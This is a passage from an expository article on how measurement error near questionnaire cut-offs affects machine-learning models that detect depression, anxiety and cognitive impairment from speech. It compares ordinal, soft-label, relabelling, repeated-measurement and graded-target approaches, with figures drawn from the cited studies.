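An error that turns a 9 into an 11 reverses a yes-or-no label but changes only 2 of CORAL's 27 answers. But the model learns the probability that the observed score reaches 10, so measurement error still flattens its probabilities.

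With CORAL alone, the AUC was 0.740 for depression, averaged over the cut-offs of 10 and 15, and 0.746 for anxiety. Abramenko and colleagues then fed the model two clips of each speaker and penalised it for giving them different values of *v*. The AUC rose to 0.771 for depression and 0.768 for anxiety. The test set contained more than 5,000 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

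Abramenko and colleagues say that the penalty reduces the effect of label noise. It cannot correct a label, because both clips come with the same PHQ-9 score and therefore share any error in it. The penalty may instead stop the model from memorising wrong labels through quirks of a single clip. The first model started to overfit after a few passes through the data, but models also overfit when every label is right. The researchers also prepared the clips differently for the second model, joining all of a speaker's recordings before cutting out a pair, which may have contributed to the gain.

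The paper reports no model trained on a plain yes-or-no label, so it does not show whether CORAL itself helped. The main practical advantage of a whole-score model is that users can choose the cut-off later. For example, the model that Tieleman and colleagues trained on total scores had an AUC above 0.80 at every cut-off from 3 to 24.

In another experiment, Abramenko and colleagues replaced the questionnaire scores with the output of a second model. This "teacher" used both the recording and a transcript, and a "student" that used only the recording was trained to reproduce the teacher's scores. The student's AUC was 0.779. A teacher's scores can be easier to learn from because they leave out variation in the PHQ-9 that can't be predicted from the recording. But this teacher's scores also reflected information from the speakers' words, so the gain may not come from cleaner labels.

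Training on the whole score also did not make the model specific to depression. The final model's depression and anxiety scores correlated at 0.999, compared with 0.846 for the two questionnaires. Abramenko and colleagues call the reason for this difference an open question, but random error in the questionnaires could explain much of it. If both questionnaires had a reliability of 0.85 and their errors were independent, the true scores would correlate at 0.846/0.85, or 0.995. The real figure is probably lower, because people completed both forms at about the same time, which likely made the errors related.

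### Softer labels near the cut-off

A developer can keep two categories but make the labels less certain near the boundary. *Improving Acne Image Grading with Label Distribution Smoothing* (2024) describes such a method for photographs of acne, where the number of spots determines the severity grade. The method spreads the label over neighbouring counts when the count is close to the border between two grades, and keeps the label more definite in the middle of a grade.

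For the PHQ-9, the softened label could be the probability that the true score is above the boundary. If the standard error is 2.5 points and all true scores near the cut-off are equally common, a score of 9 would get a label of 0.42, a score of 10 would get 0.58 and a score of 13 would get 0.92.

Softened labels no longer jump from 0 to 1 between scores of 9 and 10, but they make the flattening worse. In the earlier example, patients with an expected true score of 12.5 had a 77% chance of a true score above the boundary and a 74% chance of a positive label. Their softened labels would average only 71%, because softening adds uncertainty to scores that already contain error.

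### Redrawing the labels

Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, changed the training labels and tested the models on diagnoses clinicians had confirmed. The models detect dementia and mild cognitive impairment from answers to 14 spoken questions. Of the 720 people in the training set, 684 came from volunteer websites, social media and similar sources. Of those 684, 140 had no confirmed diagnosis and the rest had reported their own. The test set contained 150 patients from clinics: 23 with dementia, 50 with mild impairment and 77 healthy.

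The researchers relabelled the training set using online tests of memory, attention and executive function (planning and reasoning). They set the cut-offs in three ways:

- **Outside reference:** halfway between the average scores of neighbouring diagnostic groups in FLAME, an earlier study that used the same tests.
- **Verified sample:** halfway between the corresponding averages among their own clinically verified participants.
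- **Healthy range:** 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations below the average of healthy participants.

Combining these with the three kinds of test gave nine rules. For the 109 people who had taken the MoCA, a short cognitive test that clinicians use, the label came from their MoCA score instead.

The performance measure was the F-score, averaged over the categories. The table shows its average change under the best rule (memory scores with the healthy-range cut-offs) and a poor one (attention scores with the FLAME cut-offs).

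| Test set | People | Best rule | Poor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic patients, two categories | 150 | +0.083 | −0.032 |
| Clinic patients, three categories | 150 | +0.069 | +0.007 |
| Pitt, two categories | 292 | +0.040 | −0.100 |
| ADReSS, two categories | 48 | +0.050 | −0.100 |
| PROCESS-2, two categories | 400 | +0.093 | −0.103 |
| PROCESS-2, three categories | 400 | +0.090 | −0.123 |

The abstract's larger figures, such as a rise from 0.70 to 0.83, are for the single questions that improved most. The average gains are smaller but still substantial. The best rule also helped on three outside datasets, although one of them (PROCESS-2) came from the researchers' own platform. The last column shows that relabelling with a badly chosen cut-off can be worse than leaving doubtful labels alone.

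Much of the improvement seems to depend on the MoCA. Using it raised the F-score by an average of 0.094 across the nine rules, more than the best rule gained over the original labels. Of the 115 people originally labelled as having dementia or mild impairment, 91 had a MoCA score, so most of them got their new label from that test rather than from the memory rule.

The MoCA labels themselves depend on a cut-off. A score of 25 counts as mild impairment and 26 as healthy, so people near the cut-off can still be mislabelled. Pahar and colleagues therefore provide evidence that cut-off labels from a reasonable test can be better than self-reported diagnoses, but they did not test a remedy for mislabelling near the cut-off.

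As well as changing the accuracy of the labels, relabelling provided labels for the 140 people without a confirmed diagnosis and changed the share of the training set that counted as impaired. Originally, 20% of the people with a diagnosis in the training set counted as impaired, compared with 49% of the test set. Changing this share can move a model's decision threshold and therefore change its F-score, even if the new labels are no more accurate.

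### Measuring twice

A researcher can reduce random error by giving people the questionnaire twice and averaging their scores. If the two errors are independent and each has variance *s*², their sum has variance 2*s*². Halving the sum divides its variance by four, so the average has an error variance of *s*²/2 and a standard error of *s*/√2. The next table gives the chance that someone whose true score is two points from the boundary scores on the wrong side.

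| Forms averaged | *s* = 2.06 | *s* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 21% |
| 2 | 8% | 13% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% |

People very close to the boundary benefit much less from a second form. For someone half a point away, with an *s* of 2.5, the second form lowers the chance of error only from 42% to 39%.

Averaging two scores works better than requiring two positive results. A person with a true score of 11 has a 73% chance of scoring 10 or more on one form, but only a 53% chance on both. Requiring two positive results would therefore miss 47% of such people, while averaging would miss 20%. The stricter rule produces fewer false positives, but mainly because it acts like a higher cut-off.

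The errors are independent only if the person completes the two forms far enough apart that a bad night or a passing mood doesn't affect both. If the gap is too long, the person's depression may change in between, and the average would describe neither occasion. Shani and Stade also recommend measuring people repeatedly, but to track such changes.

For training, a second form is usually a poor use of money. In the earlier example of a weak predictor, a developer needed about 1,180 people with one graded score each. Using two forms per person reduces this to about 1,090 people but almost doubles the total number of forms. A second form is more useful in the test set, where adding people makes the results more precise but does not remove the bias from wrong labels.

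### Interviews and uncertain bands

An interview can also correct disagreements not caused by random error. In the 2001 validation study of the PHQ-9, the questionnaire and the interview gave different results for 72 of 580 patients. Interviewing only the 48 patients who scored 10 to 14, and using the questionnaire for everyone else, would have eliminated 40 of the 72 disagreements with 8% of the interviews.

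Interviewing only borderline patients would have worked much less well in the South African study, where most patients with major depression scored below 10 and few of those were close to the cut-off. It also makes the label a diagnosis for some people and a questionnaire score for the rest. To find out how many cases they are missing, developers would also have to interview a random sample of people with low scores.

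Another option is to let the model withhold a decision. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier model from the company where Abramenko and colleagues had worked. Three of the five authors were employees and shareholders of the company. The model gave each recording a value between 0 and 1, and the tool reported signs of depression above 0.5631 and no signs below 0.4449. For values in between, it recommended further evaluation.

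Of 4,456 people, 920 (21%) fell in the uncertain band. The reported sensitivity of 71.3% and specificity of 73.5%, measured against a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, cover only the other 3,536. These figures and the reported predictive values imply that the tool classified roughly 58% of all 4,456 people correctly and 22% incorrectly, and left the rest unclassified. Classifying everyone in the band at random would have raised the proportion correct to about 68%, but would also have misclassified about 460 more people, in addition to the roughly 970 already misclassified outside the band.

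A clinic can use this band, as with the blood test for Alzheimer's disease, because it depends only on the tool's output. But the band does little about wrong labels, because the people the model is unsure about don't necessarily have PHQ-9 scores near 10.

Leaving borderline people out of the test set makes a model look better than it is. *Validation of Soft Classification Models using Partial Class Memberships* (2013) proposes versions of sensitivity and specificity that accept partial labels, so researchers can keep such cases without forcing each into a single category. The paper's example is astrocytoma, a brain tumour. During surgery, the tissue a surgeon needs the model to classify may be between two grades.

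### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, the formula that links the true risk *p* to the apparent risk *q* can be turned around:

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

As before, *a* is the share of true positives labelled negative, and *b* is the share of true negatives labelled positive. Like the earlier correction of a model's sensitivity, the formula works only if *a* and *b* are the same for everyone. With boundary noise, it can give impossible answers.

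The earlier example had five groups of patients, with expected true scores from 3.5 to 15.5. If the groups are equally large, 12% of all true positives have negative labels, and 12% of all true negatives have positive labels. The next table applies these average error rates to every group.

| Expected true score | Apparent risk | "Corrected" risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10.2% | −2% | 6.7% |
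| 6.5 | 26.2% | 19% | 22.7% |
| 9.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12.5 | 73.8% | 81% | 77.3% |
| 15.5 | 89.8% | 102% | 93.3% |

The correction moves every risk in the right direction but too far. In the lowest group, it assumes that 12% of true negatives have positive labels, but the actual figure is 6%. At 12%, the group would have more false positives than it has positive labels, so the estimated risk is negative.

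A developer with graded scores can avoid this problem. In the example, the observed scores of patients with the same features have a standard deviation of 4.72 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 2.5. Subtracting the variances (4.72² − 2.5²) leaves 16, so the true scores have a standard deviation of 4. The normal curve then gives exactly the risks in the last column. The correction works fairly well even if the estimate of measurement error is wrong. If the developer assumed a standard deviation of 2.06 for the error instead of 2.5, the risk for an expected score of 12.5 would be 76.0%, which is closer to the true 77.3% than the uncorrected 73.8% is. The correction assumes that errors are about the same size for everyone and that scores are roughly normal among patients with the same features.

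*Using marginal standardisation to estimate relative risk without dichotomising continuous outcomes* supports part of this approach. The method fits a model to the graded outcome, then calculates the risk of being beyond a cut-off. In simulations, its estimates were generally unbiased when the model suited the data, and more precise than estimates from yes-or-no outcomes. However, the method was designed to avoid dichotomisation, so the developer would have to remove measurement error separately.

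### Graded and yes-or-no targets compared

Dichotomising an outcome in theory discards much of its information, but does not always lead to worse decisions. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used German administrative records on 274,515 jobseekers to predict who would be unemployed longest. They trained one model on days unemployed, capped at two years, and another on whether a person was among the longest-unemployed. They then compared the share of the long-term unemployed (those out of work for over a year, about 15% of cases) that each model would find if an agency could screen only a limited number of people.

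The model trained on days unemployed identified 28% of the long-term unemployed when the agency screened a tenth of jobseekers, and 56% when it screened a quarter. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe the yes-or-no model's results as "very similar", but show them only in a graph, without figures.

This result is not surprising if the features change the expected duration of unemployment but not the spread around it. People with a longer expected duration then also have a higher chance of passing one year, so both models learn the same ranking and the agency screens the same people. With 15% positives and a normally distributed outcome, the yes-or-no model would need about 2.3 times as many people to learn a weak relationship equally well, but this dataset is large enough for that loss to matter little. The features explained only 15% of the variation in duration, so neither model had much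 room to outperform the other. Administrative records of unemployment probably contain much less measurement error than a questionnaire, so the study tests the effect of dichotomisation, not of noise near the cut-off.

*The Cost of Binarizing Survival Outcomes in Clinical Prognostic Modeling* found a larger difference. Its yes-or-no, two-year models of head and neck cancer did not select smoking, but a method that used full survival times did. The two-year models had also excluded 359 of the 2,994 patients for short follow-up. To test whether this mattered, the researchers ran the survival-time method on only the remaining 2,635 patients. It still selected smoking, and it recovered eight of the nine factors it had found in the full group.

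The result was similar in a second group of 763 patients, who had surgery. The yes-or-no method did not detect the effect of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, although each additional gram per decilitre lowered the death rate by about 15%. An effect like this is spread over the whole range of survival times, so only part of it is visible at two years.

The factors chosen using full survival times also predicted the two-year outcome better. Among patients who had radiotherapy, the AUC rose from 0.797 to 0.826. A graded target can therefore help even when the final decision is yes or no.

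But the two methods differed in their statistical rules for choosing factors as well as in their targets, and a different rule might have selected smoking even with a two-year outcome. In three other cancers, the gain in ranking patients by survival was larger where the cut-off had excluded about 40% of patients than where it had excluded 17%, which suggests that excluding patients matters too.

The binary and graded targets should lead to similar decisions when the dataset is large, the features shift the whole distribution and the developer needs only a ranking for one fixed cut-off. The graded target should do better when data are scarce, when the cut-off is far into the tail, or when the aim is to find which factors matter. It is also the better choice if users may want different cut-offs. Shani and Stade advise mental health researchers to use graded measures by default and to examine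 diagnostic categories in secondary analyses.

Using yes-or-no labels instead of graded scores can matter more in small depression datasets than in large ones. Even with the cut-off at the median, where the loss is smallest for normally distributed scores, yes-or-no labels for the 23,743 speakers in the voice study's training set would be about as informative as graded scores for 15,000. That loss might hardly affect the model's AUC. Yes-or-no labels for the 189 participants in DAIC-WOZ would be about as informative as graded scores for 120, which is few enough for a model to miss a real but modest link between speech and depression.
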